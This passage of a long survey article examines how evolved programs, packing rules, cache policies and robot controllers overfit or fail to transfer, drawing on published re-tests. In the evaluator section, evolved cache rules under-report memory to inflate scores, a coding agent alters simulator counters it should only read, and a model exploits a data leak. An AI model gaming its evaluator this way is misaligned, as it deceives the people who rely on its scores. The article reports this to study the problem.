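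Even on recent benchmarks, fitting the data remains much easier than recovering the formula. For *SymbolicArena*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 664 tasks with known formulas and selected 50 as a smaller benchmark. They found a substantial gap between numerical accuracy and formula recovery across current methods, evolutionary or not.

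## Independent re-tests of published evolved programs

Most of the held-out results so far came from the researchers who evolved the programs. A re-test by other people is a stronger check because they had no part in choosing the fitness cases, the scoring code or the version of the program to publish. Researchers ran several such checks on program repair in 2015, and have run more since 2025 on programs written by LLM-driven evolution.

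### Patches that pass the tests

GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Claire Le Goues, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues developed from 2009, uses GP to repair bugs in C programs. It needs the faulty program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and other tests that already pass. Each candidate is a set of edits that delete statements or insert copies of statements from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg concentrates the edits on statements that run during the failing test. It scores each candidate by a weighted count of the tests it passes, and stops when one passes them all. In 2012, its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, for about $8 each.

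A patch can pass every test without fixing the bug. Suppose a program crashes while writing a log file, and no test checks the log. Deleting the statement that writes the log stops the crash, and the search will probably find that deletion long before a real repair.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues checked the published repairs of GenProg and two related systems. They judged that GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of 105 bugs. The overwhelming majority of the three systems' patches were equivalent to deleting functionality, and some introduced security vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

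Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, tested repair tools on small programs written by beginners, which came with two separate sets of tests. They gave the tools one set and used the other to check the patches. For programs that already passed most tests, the patches were as likely to break independent tests as to fix them. Tests that covered more of the program led to better patches. Beginners who repaired the same kind of program also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than them.

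Later results for professional code are no better. Motwani, Soto and colleagues (2020), in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, ran GenProg and three other tools on bugs from Java projects. The tools produced patches for 10.6% to 19.0% of the bugs, and only 13.8% to 46.1% of those patches passed an independent set of tests.

Language models now write many patches without an evolutionary search, and the problem is smaller but still present in these patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied three tools that work this way in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* and found that 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed tests that the projects' developers had written.

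### FunSearch's bin-packing rule

The most closely examined program from LLM-driven evolution is a short rule for online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must immediately place each one in a bin with enough room, using as few bins as possible. Two standard rules are First Fit, which chooses the oldest bin with room, and Best Fit, which chooses the fullest bin with room.

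*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes FunSearch, which evolved a function that scores every bin for each new item. The item goes into the bin with the highest score. One of these rules, c12, came from a search with 20 fitness cases. Each case was a sequence of 120 items, with whole-number sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, to be packed into bins of capacity 150.

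The score depends only on how much space would be left after adding the item. It is highest, at 4, if 2 units or fewer would be left, and falls in steps to 1 if 6 or 7 would be left. It is between 0.9 and 0.98 for 8 to 21 units, and 0.99 for anything more. The table shows the scores for an item of size 40.

| Bin | Space before | Space after | Score under c12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 2 |
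| B | 55 | 15 | 0.97 |
| C | 90 | 50 | 0.99 |
| A new bin | 150 | 110 | 0.99 |

Both Best Fit and c12 would choose bin A. Without A, Best Fit would choose B, but c12 would choose C. Without A or C, c12 would open a new bin. A new bin always has at least 50 units left after the first item, so it always scores 0.99 and c12 never leaves a gap between 8 and 21.

FunSearch's developers tested the rule on unseen cases of the same size and on larger ones from the same distribution, using 20 published cases of each size. The table shows the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a lower bound on the number needed.

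| Items in each instance | First Fit | Best Fit | c12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |

These results are evidence that c12 transfers to larger problems, and its advantage over Best Fit grows with size. On instances of the size used in the search, it saved only about one bin per four instances. With 1,000 items, it used about 2.4% fewer bins than Best Fit. But all the instances had the same range of item sizes and the same bin capacity, so the results don't show how c12 would do on a different distribution.

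### Why c12 works

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, ran c12 on 1,000 new instances of 500 items from the original distribution. It used 2.0% fewer bins than Best Fit on average, in line with the earlier result. When they varied the number of items, c12 did worse on average than Best Fit on instances with fewer than 90 items.

Their explanation starts from the smallest item size, which is 20. A bin with less than 20 units left can never hold another item, so its remaining space is wasted. Best Fit often closes a bin with 10 or 15 units left. By contrast, c12 either fills a bin almost completely or leaves enough room for another item. This works well if many more items are coming, because one of them will probably fit the remaining space closely. In a short sequence, the items run out while many bins still have large gaps.

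The explanation fits the growing advantage in the published results. It also means the search used cases not much larger than the size at which the rule stops being useful. If the fitness cases had contained 60 items instead of 120, c12 would probably have scored below Best Fit and been discarded.

The rule's failures are also easy to predict. If every item has a size of 20, seven fit in a bin of 150, but c12 puts only six in each bin because a seventh would leave a gap of 10. It therefore needs 70 bins for 420 items, while Best Fit needs 60. Every item in this sequence is within the size range that FunSearch used, and only the frequencies have changed.

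Much of c12's code is unnecessary. It never uses gaps between 8 and 21, so the separate scores for those gaps have no effect. Herrmann and Pallez simplified the rule to Best Fit if the remaining space would be below 7, and otherwise First Fit among bins that would have more than 21 units left. This version used the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8% of instances and differed by one bin on the rest.

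They then replaced the fixed numbers with two adjustable thresholds, a and b. An item goes into the tightest bin if that would leave a gap of at most a. Otherwise, it goes into the first bin that would have at least b left, or into a new bin if there isn't one. With a = 5 and b = 24, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 2.71% fewer than Best Fit. Several other pairs of thresholds worked about as well, so the result doesn't depend on these exact values.

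Two more versions use Best Fit or Worst Fit (which chooses the emptiest bin) in the second step. On each distribution tested, the best of the three versions beat the standard and evolved rules. However, the researchers chose a and b again for each distribution but left c12 and the other evolved rules unchanged. The comparison therefore shows that the idea behind c12 works more widely when adjusted, but not that one fixed rule works everywhere. Herrmann and Pallez say that their own rule is just as specialised as c12 once a and b are fixed.

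The adjustment takes a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needed up to millions of queries to a language model. But the researchers acknowledge that knowing a better rule than Best Fit existed may have helped them find theirs, an advantage FunSearch did not have.

### A program that is readable but hard to predict

FunSearch's developers said its programs tend to be interpretable, which could help people judge where a program will fail before they use it. People can work out c12's behaviour from its code, as in the example with items of size 20. This was much harder for c14, a second rule that FunSearch evolved for item sizes from a Weibull distribution. Researchers use this bell-like curve to imitate real scheduling data.

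The code for c14 is a few lines long. It calculates a score for each bin from a formula containing squares and cubes, reverses the sign unless the item fits exactly, and then subtracts the score of the bin before it in the list, so a bin's score depends partly on the order of the bins. Herrmann and Pallez could not explain the rule from the code alone and had to watch how it placed 50,000 items.

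They found that c14 roughly follows the same principle as c12. If the item exactly fills a bin, c14 uses that bin. Otherwise, it tends to choose the emptiest bin that would still have more than about 20 units left, or opens a new one. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. A simple rule with two thresholds again did better, by 0.12%.

On one other Weibull distribution, c14 did so badly that its results were off the scale of the researchers' chart, which would have been hard to predict from reading the code.

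### A benchmark of ten packing rules

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested transfer more broadly, comparing five rules from LLM-driven evolution with five designed by people on 6,064 instances from 12 published datasets. Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million, and the number of items from a few dozen to a million. Many of the datasets were originally for packing with all the items known in advance, so the researchers shuffled the items into random order.

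Their main measure was again the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a lower bound. They averaged it within each dataset and then added up the averages, so a dataset of 10 instances counted as much in the final ranking as one of 3,840. Best Fit came first overall and was best or joint best on 10 of the 12 datasets.

| Evolved rule | Source | Distribution used in the search | Result on the 12 datasets |
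|---|---|---|---|
| FS1 (the same code as c12) | FunSearch | Uniform | Second overall, joint best on one dataset |
| FS2 | FunSearch | Uniform | Eighth overall, best on one dataset |
| FSW (the same formula as c14) | FunSearch | Weibull | Last on every dataset |
| EoC | Evolution of Heuristics | Weibull | Fourth overall, best on one dataset and joint best on another |
| EoH | Evolution of Heuristics | Weibull | Never best and never worst |

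Evolution of Heuristics, a later system by Liu, Tong and colleagues, produced two rules, EoH and EoC. EoH came from a search that evolved written descriptions of ideas together with code, while EoC came from a search over code alone. EoH did better than EoC in the original tests, which all used Weibull data. EoC did better across the benchmark and also on its Weibull dataset, which has different parameters from the one used in the search. The original tests were a small set of similar cases, and they had put the two rules in the wrong order.

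The worst result was for FSW, which used 113% more bins than the lower bound on average, compared with 5.85% for Best Fit. But on data like that used in its search, with 5,000 items, FSW used only 0.69% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 4.14% for Best Fit. Which result matters depends on whether the user knows what the items will be like.

The exception was c12, which stayed close to Best Fit on most datasets. A likely reason is that its thresholds are small fixed numbers. If bins have a capacity of 10,000 and items are hundreds of units in size, very few placements leave a gap of 21 or less. The rule then nearly always chooses the first bin with enough room, as First Fit does, and First Fit is a sound general rule. c12 transferred in that it lost little, but it did not beat Best Fit overall.

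Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the evolved rules by tuning their numbers with a standard program, using five instances for each rule. Tuning made little difference across the benchmark, where the change in excess ranged from a 0.88% improvement to a 2.5% deterioration. But c12 got much worse on data like that used in the search that produced it. With 1,000 items, its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly above Best Fit's. Five instances were evidently too few to choose good thresholds, at least for this tuning program.

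The benchmark mostly tests something that the evolved rules were never selected for. Sim and colleagues accept that a trade-off between specialist and general rules is unavoidable, but object that specialists are expensive to produce. They cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment. That may be worth paying for a company that packs the same kind of items every day, but not for anyone whose items change.

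### Contest programs on private tests

Programming contests can serve as an independent test because the organisers keep some of the cases private. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) used this to check LLM-driven evolution on ten optimisation problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The study recorded runs of four published systems: EvoX, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source program that follows AlphaEvolve's approach.

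Each search ran for 100 steps, using scores on the public cases. The researchers then took each program that had set a new best public score and ran it on the private cases. They compared the last of these programs with the starting program for 30 combinations of system and problem, and converted the results into AtCoder's rating points. For scale, the site's top colour band for contestants starts at 2,800 points.

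| System | Runs scored | Private score rose | Private score fell by up to 200 points | Private score fell by more than 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The private score rose in nine runs, fell in nine and stayed the same in the other twelve. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems scored. The counts in the table put three systems at or above that level, while a more detailed list in the same paper, which includes a few more runs, puts two there. Each system has six to nine runs, so a single run makes the difference between 25% and 33%.

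Some of the changes were large. On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 rating points on the private cases and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public cases. On another, OpenEvolve's lost 1,995 points. But most of the declines were small, some of only 1, 3 and 16 points, and only three runs lost more than 200. Counting every decline as overfitting therefore makes the results look worse than the sizes of the changes do.

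Whether a system lost points on the private cases depended more on the problem than on the system. On one problem, three of the four systems lost points, so the public cases there were probably a poor guide to the private ones. Ranking the systems by public score would not have shown this. A ranking by private score would not be very reliable either, because each system had so few runs.

In the same study, the most common type of edit the searches made was to adjust numbers in the code without changing the method. The researchers tested how much such adjustments could achieve on mathematical tasks, such as arranging circles in a square. They took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their numbers, with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best score of the whole run.

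That finding doesn't imply overfitting on those tasks. A search for a good arrangement of circles produces an arrangement that anyone can measure, so the program that found it doesn't need to work on other problems. But in a contest program or a packing rule, numbers tuned to the fitness cases, such as c12's thresholds, have to work on new cases too.

### Winners chosen by luck

A noisy evaluator adds another source of error. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) re-tested evolved "scaffolds" for solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A scaffold is a program that makes a series of calls to a language model and combines its answers. The model can give different answers to the same question, so a scaffold's score varies from one evaluation to the next.

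Each scaffold's validation score was the average of three evaluations. Accuracy fell sharply on the test problems for every search method, and all the chosen scaffolds did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. When the researchers evaluated the same scaffolds ten times, the validation scores also fell, which showed that the original scores had been high partly by luck.

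The same bias appeared earlier with validation sets, but here rerunning the evaluation on the same problems is enough to reveal it. Suppose 50 scaffolds each answer correctly half the time, and each answers 30 problems three times. If every answer is independent, the best of the 50 will score about 62% on average. If that scaffold were run again on the same problems, it would score about 50% on average.

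Gideoni and colleagues also compared ShinkaEvolve with a method that samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The two methods showed no clear difference on this task after the ten evaluations. The drop in accuracy therefore came from how the researchers chose the winner, and it would affect any method that picks the best of many candidates using a few noisy scores.

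### Evolved programs that held up

Other recent results are more favourable. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, reused the bin-packing task that had produced c12, with the same item sizes, capacity and number of items. In their system, a language model can run its own experiments before it submits a program for an official score. That score came from 100 sequences hidden from the model, but the model had access to the distribution and could generate any number of practice sequences from it.

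The researchers ran the system five times with each of three language models. They then tested the final programs on the 20 published 120-item instances that FunSearch's developers had used.

| Method | Average excess over the lower bound |
|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 2.9% to 4.1%, depending on the model |
| The same system without experiments | 5.1% to 5.6% |
| OpenEvolve | 5.0% to 5.5% |
| FunSearch's rule | 5.3% |
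| Best Fit | 5.8% |

The improvement over Best Fit on unseen instances was at least three times as large as FunSearch's, and it was also clear on 100 new random sequences. On a second task, choosing the next job for a factory machine, the average delay on new streams of jobs was 0.84 to 0.86 times the delay under a reference rule, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 on the streams used for official scores. Most of the improvement therefore carried over.

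In one run, experiments helped the model find where Best Fit wasted space. It generated 400 sequences, ran Best Fit on them and found that bins with fewer than 20 units left accounted for 58% of the wasted space. The model then estimated how much waste to expect from a bin with any given amount of space, and wrote a rule that chooses the placement with the greatest expected reduction in waste. Its first official submission cut the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

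Herrmann and Pallez identified the same weakness in Best Fit when they studied c12. Here, the search used measurements on hundreds of fresh sequences as well as a score, so it had less opportunity to fit the peculiarities of a fixed set.

However, Peng and colleagues evaluated their own system, and every unseen instance came from the same distribution as the cases used in the search. The job-shop test likewise used new streams of jobs in the same five scenarios. The results are good evidence that the programs generalise to new cases within those distributions, but neither test measured transfer to different ones. A rule based on estimated waste for items of sizes 20 to 100 would probably need new estimates for other sizes.

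Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, looked for overfitting during the search. The study used a system called RoboPhD to evolve programs that answer questions by calling language models. One task was to write code for data analysis, with 100 examples for the search and 900 held out. The other was to find scientific papers, with 66 examples for the search and 267 held out.

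Such small sets make overfitting easy, especially because the model that writes the programs is shown the correct answers to the examples. RoboPhD scores its programs on a new random batch of 14 or 20 examples in each round. Its instructions also repeat that the aim is to do well on unseen problems.

Borthwick measured the held-out score at five points in each of four completed runs: the starting program, the second round, the leaders after rounds 6 and 11, and the final winner. The score rose at every step in all four runs. If the search had begun to overfit badly, the later programs should have scored lower on at least some of these tests.

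The cost of running the programs also rose at every step. The searches had a spending target for each question, and later programs used more of the available money. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra computation, which would help on new questions as much as old ones. Comparing earlier and later programs at the same cost would separate this effect from improvements in the programs themselves. Measuring five points per run could also miss a temporary fall between them.

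The final results have some independent support, because the organisation that runs the two public leaderboards scored the submitted programs. On the paper-finding task, the best one scored 0.501, against 0.433 for the best entry from another team, and cost 35% less per question. Borthwick does not claim that the programs would work on other tasks, with other models or at other prices.

These studies are compatible with the contest results. In Borthwick's runs, the cases used to score programs changed with each new batch, and the model in AgenticEvolve could generate new practice cases as needed. The contest searches had only the public cases. The differences between the studies fit the earlier evidence on random sampling, but the studies also used different tasks and models, so the number and freshness of the cases may not be the main cause.

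### When the evaluator is wrong

A high score can also come from an error in the scoring code. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) found a clear example in *VULCAN*, where they evolved rules for deciding what to remove from a cache when it is full. A cache is a small, fast store for data that a computer is likely to need again. A rule's score depends on the hit rate, the share of requests that the cache can answer.

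Each rule could keep some information about every stored object, such as when a program last requested it. This information takes up memory, and the simulator relied on each rule to report how much. After 50 rounds of evolution, several rules, including the best one, reported 16 bytes per object while using up to 40. The simulator therefore let them store more objects than the cache could really hold, which raised their hit rates.

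The rules were not as much better at choosing what to remove as the score suggested. The researchers corrected the errors by hand and ran the rules again. The best corrected rule improved on a simple first-in, first-out policy by 1.2% to 13.66% across ten sets of requests, similar to several human-designed rules.

Unlike overfitting, this problem would not show up on a held-out set, however large, if the same simulator did the scoring. A rule that under-reports its memory use would get an inflated score on new requests too.

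| Problem | New cases, same evaluator | Same cases, corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Score falls | Score stays the same |
| Faulty evaluator | Score stays high | Score falls |

The two problems can occur together. In the GenProg study, Qi and colleagues found that errors in the testing scripts had let many patches through. Some scripts checked only whether a program reported a normal exit and ignored its output. When the researchers checked the outputs properly, most of the published patches failed the original tests, so those patches had not overfitted in the usual sense. Others passed the corrected tests but were still wrong.

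Giving a language model more freedom can give it more ways to make such errors. Dwivedula and colleagues also asked a coding agent to write ten cache rules without an evolutionary search. Four changed counters in the simulator that they should only have read. Another had a memory error that could crash the program but never did during testing.

Their own system, Vulcan, lets the model write only the part of the program that makes the decision, in a restricted language that rules out memory errors and endless loops. Trusted code handles the memory and reports its size. But such restrictions can be too tight. In an earlier experiment, the model could only choose among eight objects that an existing rule had selected for removal. None of the resulting programs caused safety problems, but the best one improved on first-in, first-out by at most 7.76%, almost the same as a standard rule's 7.53%.

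Borthwick describes other faults the programmers had to correct. In earlier work with RoboPhD, the model that writes the programs found a weakness in a data service that revealed future values in a forecasting task. In the paper-finding task, another language model judged each paper from passages the evolved program supplied, without checking that they were real. Borthwick foresaw that evolution might favour invented passages and made the scoring code reject any that did not appear word for word in the source.

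Improving an evaluator removes only the faults that somebody has noticed or predicted. Someone has to find the rest by inspecting the winning programs or scoring them with separately written code. One advantage of an outside re-test over a held-out set is that people who write their own evaluator are less likely to repeat the original mistake.

### Programs in everyday use

A program that runs in a real system faces cases that did not exist when the search ended. The best-known examples come from Google, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe them in *AlphaEvolve*, which introduced the system of that name.

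One program helps to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. This resembles online bin packing, except that each job needs both processing power and memory. If a machine runs out of one, what remains of the other is wasted. AlphaEvolve used a simulator and records of past workloads to evolve a function that scores the machines for each job. The developers tested the function on more recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across the company. They report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and that measurements after its introduction agreed with the simulator.

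Another program chooses how to divide matrix calculations into smaller pieces when Google trains its Gemini language models. The developers used half of a collection of realistic matrix sizes for the search and kept the other half for testing. The paper reports that the evolved program made these calculations 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve also simplified part of a circuit for one of Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits. The chip's designers checked that the new circuit still gave correct results. This was the main question because a mistake could make the circuit's calculations wrong, whereas one in the data-centre function would waste capacity.

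The data-centre result is particularly relevant to transfer because it concerns later workloads on real machines, and the gain is large enough to matter at Google's scale. It is also consistent with the bin-packing re-tests. The function can be useful without working anywhere else, because it only has to suit one company's jobs and machines, and the records used in the search came from that company.

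But all these figures come from the developer. Outsiders cannot rerun the workloads or compare the function with a simple alternative tuned on the same records, as Herrmann and Pallez did for c12. The company also chose which successes to publish, so the paper can't show how often evolved programs did well in the simulator and then failed in use.

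## Evolved neural networks in new conditions

A program that does well in a simulator must also work on real machines, which is especially hard for a neural network that controls a robot. The network reads the robot's sensors and sets its motors many times a second. Each action changes what the sensors detect next, so a small early error can lead to situations that never arose during the search.

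The simplest form of neuroevolution keeps the network's structure fixed and changes only its weights, the strengths of its connections. To evolve a robot controller, the computer loads one set of weights, runs the robot from a starting position for a set time, and scores the result. It may repeat this from a few other positions and use the average score as the fitness. Trials take time, so there are usually few. *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Pinville, Koos and colleagues, 2011) lists 12 earlier studies of evolved robot controllers. Six of them scored each controller under a single set of conditions, and none used more than ten.

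### Memorised actions

A controller may not need any of the sensor readings in a trial, even if there are thousands. For example, a robot might start on square 0 of a corridor with a lamp on square 10. One controller could reach the lamp without using its sensors, by moving right ten times and stopping. Another could move towards the lamp until it reaches it.

| Conditions | Final square, memorised moves | Final square, using the sensors |
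|---|---|---|
| Start on square 0, as in the search | 10 | 10 |
| Start on square 4 | 14 | 10 |
| Start on square 0, wheels slip once | 9 | 10 |

If every fitness trial starts on the same square and the wheels never slip, a controller that memorises its moves gets the same score as one that responds to its sensors. A neural network can memorise the moves if it has recurrent connections, which feed its earlier activity back into it and can act as a timer. Adding a second starting position makes memorising harder but still possible, because the network could use its first sensor reading to choose between two stored sequences.

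Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, calls control "ballistic" when the robot doesn't correct its course as it moves. Controllers that use feedback usually tolerate errors better, but a ballistic controller can still succeed if the task leaves enough room for error, for example if the robot only has to stop somewhere near a lamp.

### Balancing two poles

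A well-known test of generalisation uses a simulated cart with two hinged poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. Every 0.02 seconds, the network sets the force that pushes the cart left or right. It has to keep both poles within 36 degrees of vertical without running the cart off a 4.8-metre track. In the harder version, the network receives the cart's position and the poles' angles but not their velocities.

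Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996), in *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*, concluded from earlier experiments that a network could balance a single pole without learning to calculate velocity. With two poles, it could do so by moving the cart rapidly back and forth. They introduced a fitness function that penalises this:

0.1 × t/1,000 + 0.9 × 0.75/S

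Here t is the number of steps, up to 1,000, for which both poles stay up. S is the sum, over the last 100 steps, of the absolute values of the cart's position and velocity and the long pole's angle and angular velocity. If the poles fall within 100 steps, the second term is zero. Among controllers that last all 1,000 steps, a steady one with S = 1 scores 0.775, and one that swings ten times as much (S = 10) scores about 0.17.

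Every fitness trial began with the short pole upright and the long pole tilted by one degree. To check that a controller could do more than handle that start, Gruau and colleagues also tested the best network of each generation. It had to balance the poles for 100,000 steps from the usual start, and then for 1,000 steps from as many as possible of 625 other starts, which covered every combination of five values for each of the four quantities in S. A network counted as a solution if it succeeded from at least 200 of these 625 starts.

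Stanley and Miikkulainen used the same fitness function and test in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), which introduced NEAT. They compared NEAT with Gruau's cellular encoding, which evolves instructions for growing a network, and with ESP, which evolves the neurons of a fixed structure in separate populations. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Method | Networks scored before finding a solution | Successful starts out of 625 |
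|---|---|---|
| Cellular encoding | 840,000 | 300 (48%) |
| ESP | 169,466 | 289 (46%) |
| NEAT | 33,184 | 286 (46%) |

NEAT needed about 25 times fewer evaluations than cellular encoding, but the three methods did not differ significantly in how well their solutions generalised. The solutions must have used their sensors, because no single sequence of pushes could balance the poles from nearly 300 different starts.

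The scores are less useful for judging which method generalises best, because each search ended once a network passed at least 200 starts, which tends to bring the averages closer together. Since the 625 starts helped decide when to stop, they served as a validation set rather than a held-out test set. A score of 625 may also be unachievable, because some starts may be impossible for any controller, such as those where the cart is near one end of the track and already moving quickly towards it.

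### The gap between simulation and robots

Researchers evolve robot controllers in simulation mainly to save time. Jakobi cites an experiment in which evolving a controller to avoid collisions took 65 hours on a real small wheeled robot. One of his own searches took about four hours on a computer and would have taken more than 17 months on a robot.

But a controller can depend on something that is true only in the simulation. As with the faulty cache simulator, more trials in the same simulation will not reveal the problem. In *The Transferability Approach*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) argue that good performance in simulation and successful transfer can conflict, because the most efficient simulated solutions often exploit things that the simulator models badly.

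Adding too much noise to a simulation can create the same problem it is meant to fix. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey added more noise to a simulation than the real robot experienced. Some of the evolved controllers used the extra noise and failed on the robot, which lacked it.

### Varying what the controller must not rely on

Jakobi's solution was to change the simulation between trials, because a controller can rely on noise that is always present. He varied the unrealistic features so much that a controller could do well consistently only by ignoring them. He varied the realistic features slightly, so that controllers would tolerate small errors in the simulation.

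He first tried this on a task for a Khepera, a wheeled robot about six centimetres across. The robot drove along a corridor, passed a light on one side and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation replaced the junction by moving the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another, which left a wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening. He therefore varied the sensor readings from that part of the wall at random between trials. He also varied the corridor's width, the length of the lit section and the robot's starting angle, and made the wheels pull slightly to one side.

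Jakobi loaded one evolved network onto the real robot, and it succeeded in all 60 trials. Twenty of the trials used a corridor 11 centimetres wide, although the simulated corridors had all been between 13 and 23 centimetres wide. If the trials were independent, a controller that failed one time in 20 would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 60.

In the second experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. Earlier controllers, evolved on the real robot, were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting and failed completely under flashing lights. Jakobi evolved his networks in a simulation that gave the camera random brightness values within the broad ranges expected for black walls and white shapes. One of these networks succeeded in 195 of 200 trials under the flashing lights. In three of the five failures, the robot missed the triangle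 on its first turn and ran out of time. Another failure happened while someone was polishing the rails and Jakobi was blocking the lights.

Both results are strong evidence that these two networks transferred, but they don't show how much the random variation contributed, because Jakobi did not evolve comparison networks in the same simulations without it. He also changed the type of network and the evolutionary algorithm for the camera task, because the original ones never produced a reliable controller in his simulation. That failure shows a drawback of the method, since too much variation can prevent any good controller from evolving.

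Researchers who train robots with gradient-based methods later adopted similar variation, called domain randomisation. To use it, someone still has to recognise which features of the simulation are unrealistic.

### Selecting controllers that should transfer

Koos and colleagues instead used occasional trials on the robot to learn where the simulation was accurate. Their method measures how differently a few controllers behave in simulation and on the robot, and uses these measurements to estimate the difference for the other controllers. Selection favours both high simulated performance and a small estimated difference, and keeps controllers that balance the two in different ways.

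Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) had already applied the method to a four-legged robot with eight motors. They found efficient gaits that transferred well after only a few trials on the robot. The controller moved each motor in a fixed, regular wave and used no neural network. Even a controller that repeats fixed movements can therefore transfer if selection favours movements that the simulation predicts accurately.

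*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) later combined the method with a search for many different walking gaits, and *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, by Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, applied a similar approach to a small humanoid robot. The method's main drawback is that it may reject a gait that the simulation represents badly, even if that gait would work well on the robot.

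Pinville and colleagues adapted the idea to generalisation. Their method runs every controller on a small training set but only a few controllers on a larger validation set. It estimates the validation scores of the others by comparing their behaviour in training:

Estimated score = Σ(Gᵢ/dᵢ²) / Σ(1/dᵢ²)

Gᵢ is the score of a controller already tested on the whole validation set, and dᵢ is how much its behaviour differs from the new controller's. If two tested controllers scored 80 and 40, at distances of 1 and 2, the new controller's estimated score is (80/1² + 40/2²)/(1/1² + 1/2²), or 72. In each generation, the search chooses a good controller that behaves differently from those already tested, and runs it on the whole validation set.

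Pinville and colleagues tested a method that selects controllers for their training score, estimated validation score and unusual behaviour. The tasks were a T-maze, where the correct turn depended on a sequence of two signals, and collecting balls. The evolved controllers generalised better than those from existing methods and needed two to three times fewer evaluations. However, rewarding unusual behaviour can improve a search by itself, so the benefit may not come entirely from the estimated validation scores.

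Both tasks were entirely simulated, so the results are evidence of better generalisation but not of transfer to a robot. The three remedies solve different problems and could be combined.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the simulation between trials | A list of its unrealistic features | Someone may overlook an important feature |
| Favour agreement with the robot | Some real trials during the search | The search may reject useful but poorly simulated behaviour |
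| Favour good validation scores | A larger set of cases | Every case may share the simulator's errors |

### A circuit that depended on its chip

Evolving directly on the hardware avoids simulation errors, but the solution may depend on that particular hardware. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the best-known example, an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip whose small cells a computer can reconnect by loading new settings. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using up to 100 cells and no clock.

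The final circuit worked, but it used physical properties that chip designers normally try to exclude. Some cells had no ordinary connection to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It also performed worse when he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, and it worked properly only within a limited temperature range.

This result comes from one circuit, so it can't show how often such dependence occurs. The dependence arose because every fitness test used the same part of the same chip under similar conditions, which gave no advantage to circuits that would also work elsewhere. Thompson later evolved a more robust circuit by scoring candidates on several chips under different conditions, much as Jakobi varied his simulations.

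### Networks that keep changing

A robot may also change after the search, for example if it damages a leg. Most evolved networks keep the same weights while in use, but in a plastic network the connections keep changing in response to the network's own activity.

Najarro and Risi (2020) evolved such networks in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*. Evolution did not choose the weights, which were random at the start of each trial. It chose a separate rule for each connection, which changed the weight at every step according to:

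Change in weight = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

Here x and y are the activities of the neurons at the two ends of the connection, and evolution sets η, A, B, C and D. The network receives no score or error signal while it runs.

In one experiment, networks controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The fitness trials used an undamaged body and one with a damaged leg, and the researchers then tested the networks on a body with different leg damage. The plastic networks could still walk, usually after fewer than 100 steps of adjustment, whereas networks with fixed weights largely failed.

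Najarro and Risi evolved both types of network, so this comparison tests the benefit of plasticity, not of evolution. The plastic networks also had five evolved numbers for each connection instead of one, which gave evolution more to adjust. The result is good evidence that plasticity can help with unfamiliar damage, but it comes from one simulated robot, and the damage was similar to that used in the search. Pinville and colleagues had classed earlier plastic networks as a remedy for small changes, and this experiment doesn't show that plastic networks can adapt to a completely different body.

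### Fine-tuning language models

To learn whether evolution itself affects generalisation, researchers have to compare it with another method of training the same network on the same cases. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) came close to making this comparison, using language models of about 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

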